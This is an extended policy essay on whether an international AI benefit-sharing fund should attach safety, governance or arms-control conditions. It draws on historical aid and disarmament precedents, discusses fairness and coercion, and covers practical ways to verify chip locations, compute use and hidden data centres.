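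In practice, the narrow conditions had the most effect. The United States usually paid contractors to supply cranes, cutting tools and railway wagons, or to do the dismantling, and gave the governments little cash. American officials could then check in person whether a missile had been dismantled. Critics argued that the help still freed up Russian money for new weapons, a risk the programme could limit but not remove.

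Over about two decades, the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles and 33 missile submarines. Deactivating a warhead meant taking it off its missile or out of service. Russia dismantled the warheads itself, without American observers, so the Americans had good evidence about the missiles but much less about what happened to the warheads.

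These numbers don't show how many of the cuts happened because of the money. Russia had already promised many of them in the START treaty, which came with its own inspections, and it could not afford to maintain everything it had inherited. The payments probably made the cuts faster and safer, but they didn't have to persuade Russia to give up weapons it was determined to keep.

The programme also wasted money when it relied on a recipient's intentions. The United States spent almost $100 million on a plant to dispose of fuel from dismantled Russian missiles without getting a binding commitment from Russia to deliver the fuel. By the time the plant was ready, Russia had used the fuel to launch commercial satellites.

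The broader conditions also caused trouble. In 2002, the Bush administration could not certify that Russia was committed to complying with its chemical and biological weapons agreements, and new projects stopped for months until Congress allowed a waiver. Enforcing that condition delayed the destruction of other weapons that the United States wanted destroyed. Russia let the original agreement expire in 2013, when it was richer and less willing to have Americans at its military sites.

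### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads and 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory when it became independent. Russia controlled the launch codes. Ukraine might eventually have gained control of the weapons, but it would have had to pay to maintain them and would have risked isolation from the West while its economy was collapsing.

In January 1994, Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send all the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia, which would dismantle them and supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations in return. Within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would send fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Because the deliveries were staged, if either country had stopped early, the other would have lost only part of what it was owed. The United States gave Russia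 $60 million in advance to help it start and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. The last warhead left Ukraine in June 1996.

Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The American negotiators called these promises "assurances" and not "guarantees" because they did not want to commit the United States to defending Ukraine in a war. The memorandum required consultations if questions arose about the promises. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, help was to come through the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

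Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Historians disagree about whether Ukraine could have kept a usable nuclear force, and whether one would have prevented the war. Either way, the invasions damaged trust in such agreements. Ukraine gave up weapons it could not get back. It received the fuel and money it was promised in return, but Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. A government asked to dismantle a military programme under an AI treaty will probably remember this, and may want a tangible benefit rather than a promise about the future.

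### Pathogen samples for vaccines

Poor states have more bargaining power when they have something that rich ones need. In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians would not be able to afford. Scientists abroad needed the samples to track how the virus was changing. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a framework under which companies that use its flu network contribute to preparing for pandemics, and those that receive virus samples commit to sharing some of their products or technology.

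The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend this exchange to other pathogens with pandemic potential. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

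Governments left the rules of this system to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, and as of early December 2026 it was not in force. Developing countries have pushed for binding contracts for anyone who uses the samples, while several rich countries with large drug companies have worried that strict terms would slow research. The United States, which has left WHO, has sought access to samples through its own health-aid deals with individual countries. If enough countries accept such deals, the others will have less bargaining power.

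A genetic sequence, like the weights of an AI model, is easy to copy. Once a country has uploaded it to an open database, companies anywhere can use it, and the country has little leverage left. This is why developing countries want the terms settled before they share sequences.

Most potential recipients of an AI fund have nothing as urgent to offer as a sample of a new virus. Some have minerals, cheap electricity or language data that AI developers lack. Reports of AI accidents might be the closest equivalent, because banks elsewhere could learn from an AI failure at a Kenyan bank. A fund could promise quick security fixes to countries that report accidents, so that the reporting condition would be part of an exchange rather than a demand attached to charity.

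### Can aid buy better policies?

Development aid has long carried governance conditions. In the 1980s and 1990s, the World Bank lent money to governments that promised reforms such as lower tariffs or smaller budget deficits. Many took the money and did not reform. In *The Failure of Conditionality* (1997), Paul Collier describes how Kenya got money from the World Bank four times in 15 years by promising the same agricultural reform.

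David Dollar and Jakob Svensson studied 272 of these reform programmes in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000). Domestic political factors, such as whether voters had elected the government and how long it had been in power, predicted fairly well whether a reform would succeed. After accounting for those factors, they found that the number of loan conditions and the time World Bank staff spent on the loan did not help. This suggests that an AI fund should look for governments that already want safety rules and help them, because a longer list of demands is unlikely to convert the others.

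Some economists concluded that donors should reward good policies that already exist. The best-known support for this idea is Craig Burnside and Dollar's *Aid, Policies, and Growth* (2000). Using data on 56 developing countries from 1970 to 1993, they found that aid increased economic growth in countries with low inflation, sound budgets and open trade, but did little where policies were poor. If they were right, donors could get more growth from the same money by favouring countries with good policies.

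When William Easterly, Ross Levine and David Roodman repeated Burnside and Dollar's analysis in 2004 with more countries and four more years of data, the effect was no longer statistically significant. This showed that the original result was too fragile to rely on, not that aid is useless or that policy doesn't matter. Burnside and Dollar replied with newer data in which aid seemed to work better in countries with good institutions. Other economists found that aid helped growth regardless of policy, or found no clear effect. Data from a few dozen countries with very different histories may not be enough to settle the question.

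Even if Burnside and Dollar were right about where aid works best, their result would not show that offering aid makes a government improve its policies, which is what a governance condition is supposed to do.

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency created in 2004, allows a better test. It offers large grants to poor countries that score well on a published list of indicators, compiled mostly by outside organisations, on subjects such as corruption, civil liberties and girls' education. A country normally has to score above the median for countries with similar incomes on at least half of the indicators, and must pass the corruption indicator. A government can see which indicators it fails before it applies.

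Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc found some evidence of an incentive effect in a 2006 working paper. After the MCC's creation, countries that could qualify improved on 25% more indicators than before, allowing for general trends. In *Does Conditionality Work?* (2012), Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher looked specifically at corruption. They found a strong response soon after the United States announced the scheme, but it weakened as governments became less certain when the money would arrive and how much they would get.

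Both results are encouraging for an AI fund with a short, public list of entry conditions. But indicators of this kind partly measure experts' opinions, which can improve because a government is trying to look better. The rewards also did not prevent coups in Madagascar and Mali, whose grants the MCC ended in 2009 and 2012. Mali's grant was worth about $460 million, but most of it would never have gone to the soldiers who took power.

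### When a rival donor is present

Donors may also compete with each other by lowering their demands. Diego Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied World Bank loans to African countries from 1980 to 2013. The loans had about 15% fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in the Chinese aid a country received. He did not find the same pattern for aid from Kuwait or the United Arab Emirates.

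The most likely explanation is that a government with a Chinese offer can refuse strict terms, and the World Bank wants to keep lending. China might also choose countries that the World Bank would have treated leniently anyway. Hernandez accounted for many differences between countries but could not rule this out, because Chinese aid was not assigned at random. He counted conditions, so his result doesn't show whether governments kept fewer promises or whether the missing conditions would have been useful.

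An AI fund would face this competition from the start, because China already offers AI help with few visible conditions. If the fund's staff had targets for how much money to give out, they would have another reason to drop a condition when a government objected.

### Grants that depend on results

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, wanted to avoid these arguments about policy by paying for results. In its early years, it usually approved five-year grants but committed money for only the first two years. It then rated each programme against targets, such as the number of people on HIV treatment or mosquito nets delivered, and decided whether to fund the other three years. The UN report on the proposed AI fund presents this model as an option.

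The Global Fund's performance ratings affected funding less than its design suggests. *Performance-Based Financing at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria* (Victoria Fan and colleagues, 2013) examined 508 grants. Programmes with better ratings were more likely to receive some money in the second phase, but ratings had no clear relationship with how much they received. Outsiders also could not reproduce the ratings, because staff used their own judgement and the underlying data were not public. A recipient that expected roughly the same amount whatever its rating had only a weak financial reason to improve.

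The Global Fund had a good reason not to be too strict, because cutting off a badly run HIV programme could leave patients without the drugs that kept them alive. It has still sometimes suspended funding, as in August 2005, when it stopped its grants to Uganda over mismanagement. It restored them within about three months, after the government agreed to new controls. The short suspension probably put more pressure on officials than on patients, because the fund allowed essential treatment to continue. An AI fund could similarly keep a hospital's diagnostic model running while it suspended computing time for new projects.

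A field experiment in Rwanda gives clearer evidence that payment by results can work. The government began paying some health centres extra for each service they provided, and gave the others the same average increase in funding without conditions. This let Paulin Basinga and colleagues (2011) separate the effect of the incentive from that of the extra money. Births in health centres rose by 23% more under payment by results, and many more young children came for check-ups, but full immunisation of children did not improve.

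Payment by results also rewards exaggeration. Gavi, the vaccine fund, used to pay countries $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. Stephen Lim and colleagues (2008) compared those reports with independent household surveys. Countries had reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys suggested about 7.4 million. Some of the difference may have come from poor records rather than fraud. An AI fund that paid for each accident report might receive many reports of trivial accidents. If it instead cut payments after serious accidents, countries might not report them.

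### Features that went with compliance

In the clearest successes, the payer could verify what it was paying for. Dismantled missiles and warheads delivered to Russia are hard to fake, and household surveys or air samples can expose false reports about vaccines or CFCs. Conditions requiring "better economic policy" gave governments much more room to argue that they had complied. By this standard, a fund could more easily pay for a working AI incident office than for a responsible national approach to AI.

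But Chinese factories completed projects that were easy to see while the country's total use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew. China complied only after the fund tied payments to that total. Similarly, an inspector who confirms that one data centre is empty learns very little about a country with ten others.

Timing also mattered. Ukraine exchanged warheads for fuel in matched steps, and China received its halon money a year at a time. The promises that failed were often those due after the other side had delivered, including Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Old nuclear aid deals failed in a similar way when suppliers handed over reactors and relied on a general promise of peaceful use.

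Most of the recipients that complied were also paid to do something they found acceptable. China wanted modern refrigerator factories, and Ukraine had weapons it could not launch or afford to keep. None of these programmes clearly paid a government to give up a military capability it controlled, could afford and badly wanted to keep, which is what an arms-control condition would require of a leading AI power.

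## Is it fair to withhold AI benefits from states that refuse the terms?

A condition can change what a government does and still be unfair to the people who live under it. Its fairness depends mostly on what the fund withholds and what it asks for in return. It is hard to defend denying hospitals a diagnostic tool because their government won't open its military data centres to inspectors, but much easier to defend keeping a large training cluster from a government that won't secure it.

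People also disagree about whether AI benefits are a gift or something owed. Someone who gives a gift can usually choose the terms. But if rich countries owe poorer ones a share of AI's gains, holding it back until the poorer countries agree to something else is more like withholding wages.

### Do poorer countries have a claim to AI's gains?

Companies that build frontier AI create risks for people who have never used their products. If someone used a model to design a pathogen, the epidemic could reach villages in Malawi that had gained nothing from AI. Dennis and colleagues point out that misuse could do more harm in poorer countries, which have less money to respond. The villagers can't opt out of the risk, and nobody could properly compensate them after a catastrophe, so it seems fair to give them some of the gains beforehand.

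Some countries also supply minerals and data used to build AI. In a speech to the UN in September 2026, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that developing countries may come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data. Wiaterek and Snoeij add that to speak of sharing "benefits" seems to deny the extraction behind the profits. On this view, the fund would partly be paying these countries what they are already owed.

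These arguments show that some countries and companies owe something, but not that they owe computer chips. A factory that pollutes a river should compensate its neighbours without requiring them to change how they vote, but nobody would expect it to compensate them with more of the pollutant. The villagers in Malawi have a claim to lower risk as well as to compensation, and so do villagers in Zambia. A fund shouldn't compensate one group in a way that endangers the other.

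Whether it is fair to withhold benefits also depends on which country pays for them. The argument from risk applies mainly to the United States and China, where companies train most frontier models. Norwegian companies train none, so a contribution from Norway would be closer to a gift.

International law gives some support to a basic entitlement to AI's benefits. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. But it places the main duty on each person's own government and doesn't specify how much other states should help. The United States has never ratified it.

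Guterres told the New Delhi summit that "AI must belong to everyone" and asked for money for skills, data and affordable computing, not for the means to train frontier models. The claim is strongest for this basic help, which does a lot of good and adds little risk.

### Who suffers when a government refuses?

Suppose a fund offers a health ministry a model that reads chest X-rays, on condition that inspectors can enter a defence ministry data centre. If the generals refuse, a woman with tuberculosis loses the chance of an early diagnosis because of a decision she had no part in and, under a dictatorship, could not have changed. The generals may lose nothing, because they can afford private clinics.

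Critics can fairly compare this to collective punishment, which the laws of war forbid because it makes people suffer for what others have done.

Supporters of conditions can argue that a fund with a limited budget will have to turn some countries away with or without conditions. If 20 countries apply and the fund can afford ten, choosing the ten that accept safety rules may help just as many patients. A patient in a country that refuses the rules has no stronger claim to a diagnosis than a patient in a neighbouring country who would get it instead.

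This is a good reply when the fund is sharing out chips or engineers' time. It is much weaker for finished software, because serving one more hospital costs little. It also fails if the hospital already uses the software, since doctors will have planned their work around it.

A fund can sometimes avoid the problem by dealing directly with hospitals, universities or charities when a government refuses its terms. The government would then lose only the help meant for itself. It might still block the project, but in that case it would be to blame for the loss.

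Donors should share some tools whatever a government does, because withholding them would hurt everyone. Dennis and colleagues give the example of satellite tracking data, which the United States shares with other countries, including China, so that satellites don't collide. Sharing software that detects epidemics also protects the donor.

### Terms that others wrote

At the UN in September 2026, many leaders demanded a say in AI rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Mia Mottley of Barbados as saying AI must be "governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that Congolese foreign minister Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in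 creating. The South Centre argues that talks on AI governance are legitimate only if developing countries have an equal voice in them.

Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that two civil society coalitions from developing countries denounced the emerging AI order as illegitimate. The coalitions say in a joint statement, published by the African digital rights organisation CIPESA (2026), that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity.

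People will often accept a rule they dislike if they had a fair chance to influence it, but a government that had no such chance is just obeying someone stronger. Outsiders are also likely to write worse rules. An accident-reporting law drafted in Washington might be designed for a regulator with 50 engineers when the country's regulator has three.

The usual argument is that donors don't need anyone's permission to decide how to spend their own money, which is convincing as long as recipients have other options. Norway, for example, can pay for schools in Malawi without a vote at the UN, and Malawi can say no. But if the few suppliers of advanced chips all agree on the same terms, a country that refuses them can't get the chips. The terms then work much like a law, and the countries living under them have a stronger claim to help write them. Nuclear suppliers made their conditions effective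 by agreeing on them, and if AI suppliers did the same, they would have a greater duty to consult recipient countries.

Giving developing countries a say in the terms doesn't mean giving them a veto, and they disagree about what they want. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called for a UN convention on AI, while India's foreign minister stressed each nation's right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

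No set of terms would please all four governments, but a fund could still use a fair procedure, such as giving donors and recipients equal seats on its committee, as the ozone fund does. It could also specify results and leave the methods to each country, in line with the South Centre's call for "interoperability, not uniformity" in AI regulation. For example, a fund could require members to tell each other about a serious accident within a week, and let each government decide which office sends the report.

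Many critics of how rich countries write the rules still want strict rules. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN from one of the two coalitions, calls for binding standards, compulsory risk assessments before companies release high-risk systems, and a moratorium on some uses. These demands are stricter than anything in the UN's plan for a fund. Wiaterek and Snoeij also helped write *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a proposal that tries to balance access with safety.

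### What donors and recipients owe everyone else

Another argument for conditions is that AI's risks cross borders. Suppose thieves steal a powerful model from a badly guarded data centre in one country and use it to attack hospitals in another. The patients have a complaint against both the government that neglected security and the donor who delivered the chips without asking about it.

Dennis and colleagues warn that the harm from misuse and riskier competition could outweigh the benefits of sharing, so they want safety measures considered in every plan. O'Keefe treats care as a duty of every member of his proposed coalition. Guterres, who supports the fund, also says that "AI must be safe for everyone".

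Poor countries have good reasons to want such rules, since a government with few cybersecurity staff depends heavily on its neighbours being careful. The Group of 77 (2026) calls safe AI, accountability and human oversight essential. It adds that "these principles must be accompanied by concrete support", because many of its members can't afford to apply them alone.

Donors are responsible only for what their help makes possible, which varies widely. An X-ray model adds almost nothing to a country's military power, so donors' responsibility for the model can't justify inspecting a military data centre. Aid for a hospital project would also free up very few of the country's own chips for other work, though a large donated cluster might free up thousands.

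Donors are also responsible for the good they fail to do. If an X-ray tool would have found 1,000 more cases of tuberculosis, a donor who withholds it because of a remote risk has to weigh those missed cases against that risk. Shettima's remark about paranoia applies here, because people who already have good hospitals may find it easier to give up a medical tool for the sake of safety than people who don't. This is another reason to involve recipients in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

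A more practical argument for conditions is that voters may refuse to pay for a fund without them, just as the US Congress refused general aid to the Soviet Union in 1991. Rich countries already give less than they promised. In 2023, only five of the 31 donors that Dennis and colleagues counted exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. If the alternative is no fund at all, a fund with conditions could well help more people.

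That might be a good reason for a poor country to accept the conditions, but it doesn't make them fair. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who argues that parents should pay his ransom because children should be with their parents, and these parents will get their child back only if they pay. The conclusion may be correct, but the kidnapper is in no position to argue for it, because he is the one who won't return the child unless they pay.

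A donor that says the fund will collapse without conditions is in a similar position if it owes the money, but the comparison is unfair if the money is a gift. A UN official could make the same argument honestly, since the official doesn't control any donor's budget.

### When is a conditional offer coercive?

The Global Digital Justice Forum complains that powerful countries have "arm-twisted" developing ones into technology deals that don't suit them. Whether an offer is coercive in this way depends on what it is compared with.

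In *Coercion*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener explains that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines for this comparison, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. He imagined a man who beats his slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave.

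Other philosophers think that even a genuine offer can be coercive. Zimmerman considers an offer coercive if the person making it also stops the other from finding something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. Feinberg thought an offer could coerce someone whose only alternative was unacceptable, even if the person making the offer had done nothing to cause that situation.

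#### A medical service

Suppose a state can use the X-ray model only if it allows inspection of its defence ministry. Judged against what normally happens, this is an offer if the state's hospitals have never used the model, but a threat if they have relied on it for two years.

By the moral standard, the proposal may be a threat in both cases. If the fund can serve another hospital at very little cost, patients have a strong claim to the service, so the fund would be withholding something it ought to provide. The proposal is probably coercive in Feinberg's sense too, because refusing it would leave people with a dangerous disease undiagnosed. It would also be coercive in Zimmerman's sense if the donors' export controls prevented the ministry from buying chips to run a similar model itself.

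Feinberg's test isn't enough on its own, though, because it also applies to conditions that nobody minds. The fund might require a doctor to check the model's results and the hospital to protect patients' records. The patients are just as desperate, but these conditions are for their own good.

The inspection demand is objectionable because it has nothing to do with X-rays. Kiener describes a similar view of blackmail, in which someone has the right to report a crime but not to use the threat to get something unrelated. A fund may sometimes have the right to end a medical service, but it shouldn't use sick people to pressure a defence ministry.

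#### A large training cluster

Suppose the fund offers a government 10,000 advanced chips, enough to train a powerful general-purpose model. In return, the government must protect the model's weights from theft, keep records of large training runs and let inspectors visit the cluster.

Governments don't normally receive such clusters, so by the first standard this is an offer. It is an offer by the moral standard too, because no state has a right to receive, without any safeguards, equipment that could seriously endanger others. A government that refuses has acceptable alternatives, since it can still use existing models and rent smaller amounts of computing time. Building its own cluster would be harder. A South Centre policy brief cites an estimate that data centres in Africa can cost 10% to 20% more per megawatt than the global average.

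Zimmerman's test is harder to pass. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which suppliers would refuse chips to countries without certified AI regulation, blocking the main alternative to the suppliers' own offer. If the danger is real and the suppliers hold their own companies to the same rule, they are only denying other countries something that nobody should have without safeguards. If they mainly want to protect their lead, a government offered these terms has good grounds for calling the offer coercive.

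#### Does pressure make consent worthless?

Unequal bargaining power doesn't void an agreement. Almost every international agreement is between unequal states, and a small country can gain more from one than a large country does. Kiener notes that pressure can be wrong without being serious enough to invalidate consent.

Still, unfair conditions are likely to be fragile. A government that signed to avoid losing something it had a right to has a better excuse for breaking its promise later, and the next government can say that its predecessor had no real choice.

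Recipients can make their consent more meaningful by bargaining harder. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest studying regional alliances and the leverage developing countries already have. India, for instance, was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. A dozen small states negotiating together could turn down a bad condition that each would have accepted alone.

### Double standards

Dunya News reports that President Donald Trump has called concerns about AI risks a "hoax". His government would find it awkward to tell Malawi to spend scarce money on AI safety. Many developing countries already complain of a similar double standard under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the nuclear powers have kept their own weapons.

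A condition such as securing data centres can be worthwhile even if the donor doesn't meet it at home. But double standards give recipients a reason to doubt the donor's motives. They also make the conditions less useful, because most of the danger comes from the countries with the most advanced AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) argues that broad cooperation must not make leading states and developers less accountable. A fund could easily have that effect if it inspected countries with a few hundred chips while nobody inspected the leading laboratories.

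The charge of hypocrisy doesn't apply equally to all donors. Finland and Norway's call for oversight of frontier AI, which 22 leaders supported at its launch, includes independent evaluation and testing before release, so Norway would not be hypocritical if it attached similar terms to its own money. Recipients could still object that their efforts would achieve little while the United States and China did as they liked. That objection concerns whether the condition works and would give them no grounds to accuse Norway of bad faith.

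One remedy is to make obligations reciprocal, as in O'Keefe's coalition, where the United States would have to regulate its own frontier AI too. But O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient with their most important companies, and that it may be harder to get them to regulate their own AI projects than private ones. A formally equal rule might therefore constrain a small recipient much more than a powerful donor.

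The Global Digital Justice Forum prefers "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations. All countries share the duty to act, but those that did more to cause the problem and can afford more have to do more. Applied to an AI fund, this could mean that the leading AI states accept the strictest inspections and pay for everyone else's. Recipients would have longer deadlines, and their duties might begin only once the money arrived.

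A dangerous model is just as dangerous if someone steals it from a poor country as from a rich one. It makes sense to give poorer countries more time and money, and less paperwork, but not weaker security requirements for the same model. If a country can't afford the security, donors should pay for it or keep the model elsewhere and provide access over the internet.

Full reciprocity would also let the United States or China block a fund by refusing to take part. A more workable rule is that no donor may ask a recipient to accept limits that the donor doesn't accept for comparable systems at home. Norway could then go ahead without waiting for the United States. The United States could attach a security standard to its money only if American companies had to meet it too.

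### Which conditions would be fair?

A fund should not make basic services, such as diagnostic tools or flood warnings, depend on a government's military policy, its votes at the UN or its choice of supplier. It also should not cut off a service people already rely on over something unrelated their government did. If officials steal from a project, the fund can stop paying them and find someone else to keep the service running.

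Programme conditions are the easiest to justify. A fund can fairly ask recipients to account for its money, secure its equipment and keep people from misusing it, because the fund shares responsibility for what people do with the money and equipment it provides.

Governance conditions need more justification. Requiring a national law on reporting AI accidents could be fair if recipients had a real part in writing its terms, the fund paid for the reporting office, and the donors reported their own accidents. A government might still dislike the law and turn down the money, but it would have little reason to call the offer unjust.

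An arms-control condition can be fair when the benefit could add to a country's military power, or when both sides give up something similar. The United States and China could reasonably agree to inspect each other. A government that wanted a frontier training cluster might also have to open its other large data centres to inspection, since it could secretly run copies of its new model there. Donors could fairly require this only if they opened their own data centres too.

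## How could conditions be written, checked and enforced?

A fund can check fairly well what happens on the chips it pays for, but it has little chance of finding a small data centre that a government wants to hide. The conditions most likely to work cover registered chips, the security of the buildings that hold them, and the largest computing jobs that run on them. Even these conditions would need auditors whom both donors and recipients trust, and penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating.

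### Two proposals to build on

In a framework published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in December 2025, Adan and colleagues define benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". The framework combines the redistribution of economic gains, the transfer of technology and skills, and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. A fund that gave out a model able to help design pathogens would not meet this definition, no matter how many people found the model useful.

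The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's post *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggests that Indian supercomputers could be used to host multilingual models, provide credits for computing time, and train officials and developers from partner countries. It also suggests that countries could share datasets and that patent holders could pool their AI patents, as some have done for medicines.

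The post's safeguards are mostly licences and reviews. Developers would release models under responsible-use licences, and researchers from developing countries would lead a study of AI's benefits and harms there after release. These safeguards are probably enough for an app that advises farmers. But a licence won't stop someone who has downloaded a model and means to misuse it, and a fund that hands out thousands of chips would need stronger checks.

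In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes an international body modelled on the IAEA to oversee large-scale computing. Members would have to report how much computing they used for training, the type and size of each model, whether it had passed safety tests, and any limits on its use. Chips would produce many of these records automatically. The body would look more closely if a member missed a report, if its chips' activity didn't match the work it had declared, if someone made a credible complaint, or if a training run passed an agreed size.

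A member that broke the rules would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring. If it didn't, the certifying body would suspend its certification, which would limit its use of the shared system. Serious or repeated violations would go to a multilateral enforcement body, and other states could then impose export controls or cut the member off from shared compute.

Gomes would start with only three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every large training run. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, so that nobody could secretly copy them. Chips would also regularly confirm that they were following the rules, and a chip that missed this check would lose some abilities but keep running. Most of this depends on security features that many existing chips lack, and older chips will stay in use for years, so a fund starting in 2027 would have to rely more on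 people and paperwork.

### What can a fund check?

The location of registered chips is the easiest thing to check. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten methods for checking compliance with American export rules. All ten methods could be ready in about a year. The ratings are judgements, not test results. They rate three methods as highly effective: visiting the site, asking for randomly chosen chips to be returned, and measuring how quickly a chip responds to a signal.

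The last method works because a signal can't travel faster than light, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server that contacted it. The software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and a network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The method can't track chips in transit, and a skilled cheat might fake the timing.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told a congressman the company could track its chips' location, though the American chip industry has publicly questioned whether tracking would work. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some way of detecting diverted chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December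 2026 to add it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. If the act becomes law, a fund that buys American chips could use the same detection system.

Random requests for chips are simpler. An inspector picks serial numbers from a register, and the owner has a day or two to send those chips to a nearby office. Suppose a site with 6,000 chips has secretly sold 5% of them. If the inspector asks for 50, the chance that all 50 are still there is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the site has sold only 1%, the chance is about 60%, so a small sale could go unnoticed for several rounds.

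Site visits can also miss violations. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors fake servers with copied serial-number stickers, and that one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials and make sure the equipment works. Visits also need to be unpredictable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which could give a site time to move equipment before inspectors arrive.

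Auditors can partly check whether a site meets security standards. They can examine locks, access records and staff vetting, and hire people to attempt a break-in. A good result shows that the site took sensible precautions, but a spy may still work there.

Incident reports are harder to check because nobody knows how many there should be. A country that reports no accidents may be careful or may be hiding them. The fund could compare the country's reports with news stories, hospital complaints and AI companies' own records. It should punish a government for hiding an accident, but not for the accident itself.

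For large training runs, auditors can use a cloud provider's bills and records to estimate how much computing each customer used:

computing used = peak speed × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

An Nvidia H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, nearly two-thirds of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. A customer could hide a run of this size by splitting it among several providers, so the providers would have to share their records to detect it.

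It is much harder to know what a computing job is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements such as power use may show whether chips are developing a model or running a finished one. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could improve this method by briefly viewing the code for some jobs to learn what each kind looks like from outside. Even then, the measurements would not reliably distinguish a medical model from a military one. Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, because a front company can make almost any purpose look normal. They add that some of the most worrying uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

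Undeclared data centres are the biggest gap in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can usually spot a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, because it needs about 10 megawatts of power and large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 is harder to spot because it can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, and a government that worked hard at concealment might be able to hide a site several times larger. Intelligence agencies, however, may be able to spot smaller ones.

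A hidden site of 10,000 chips could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in less than five days, and one of 1,000 could do it in about seven weeks. A fund therefore can't verify a promise that nobody in a country will train a model of that size. Verification could improve over time if the few companies that make advanced chips reported every sale. Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking is feasible today, but it wouldn't find chips already hidden.

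### Who decides whether a state has complied?

No international body currently has the job of writing, checking and enforcing such conditions for AI. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* explains that Finland and Norway have only called for exploring one.

The quickest option would be to let the United States check American chips, since it already licenses their export. But according to Avellar and Grunewald, the agency responsible has a small budget and outdated technology. Many recipients would also doubt its impartiality. An inspector who can look inside a data centre may be able to steal from it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the choice of authority affects both how much of a security risk verification creates and whether states will accept it.

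Avellar and Grunewald suggest using private auditors accredited by the US government. A fund could do the same, but it should choose and pay the auditors itself, because auditors who depend on a data centre's operator for their next contract have a reason to be lenient.

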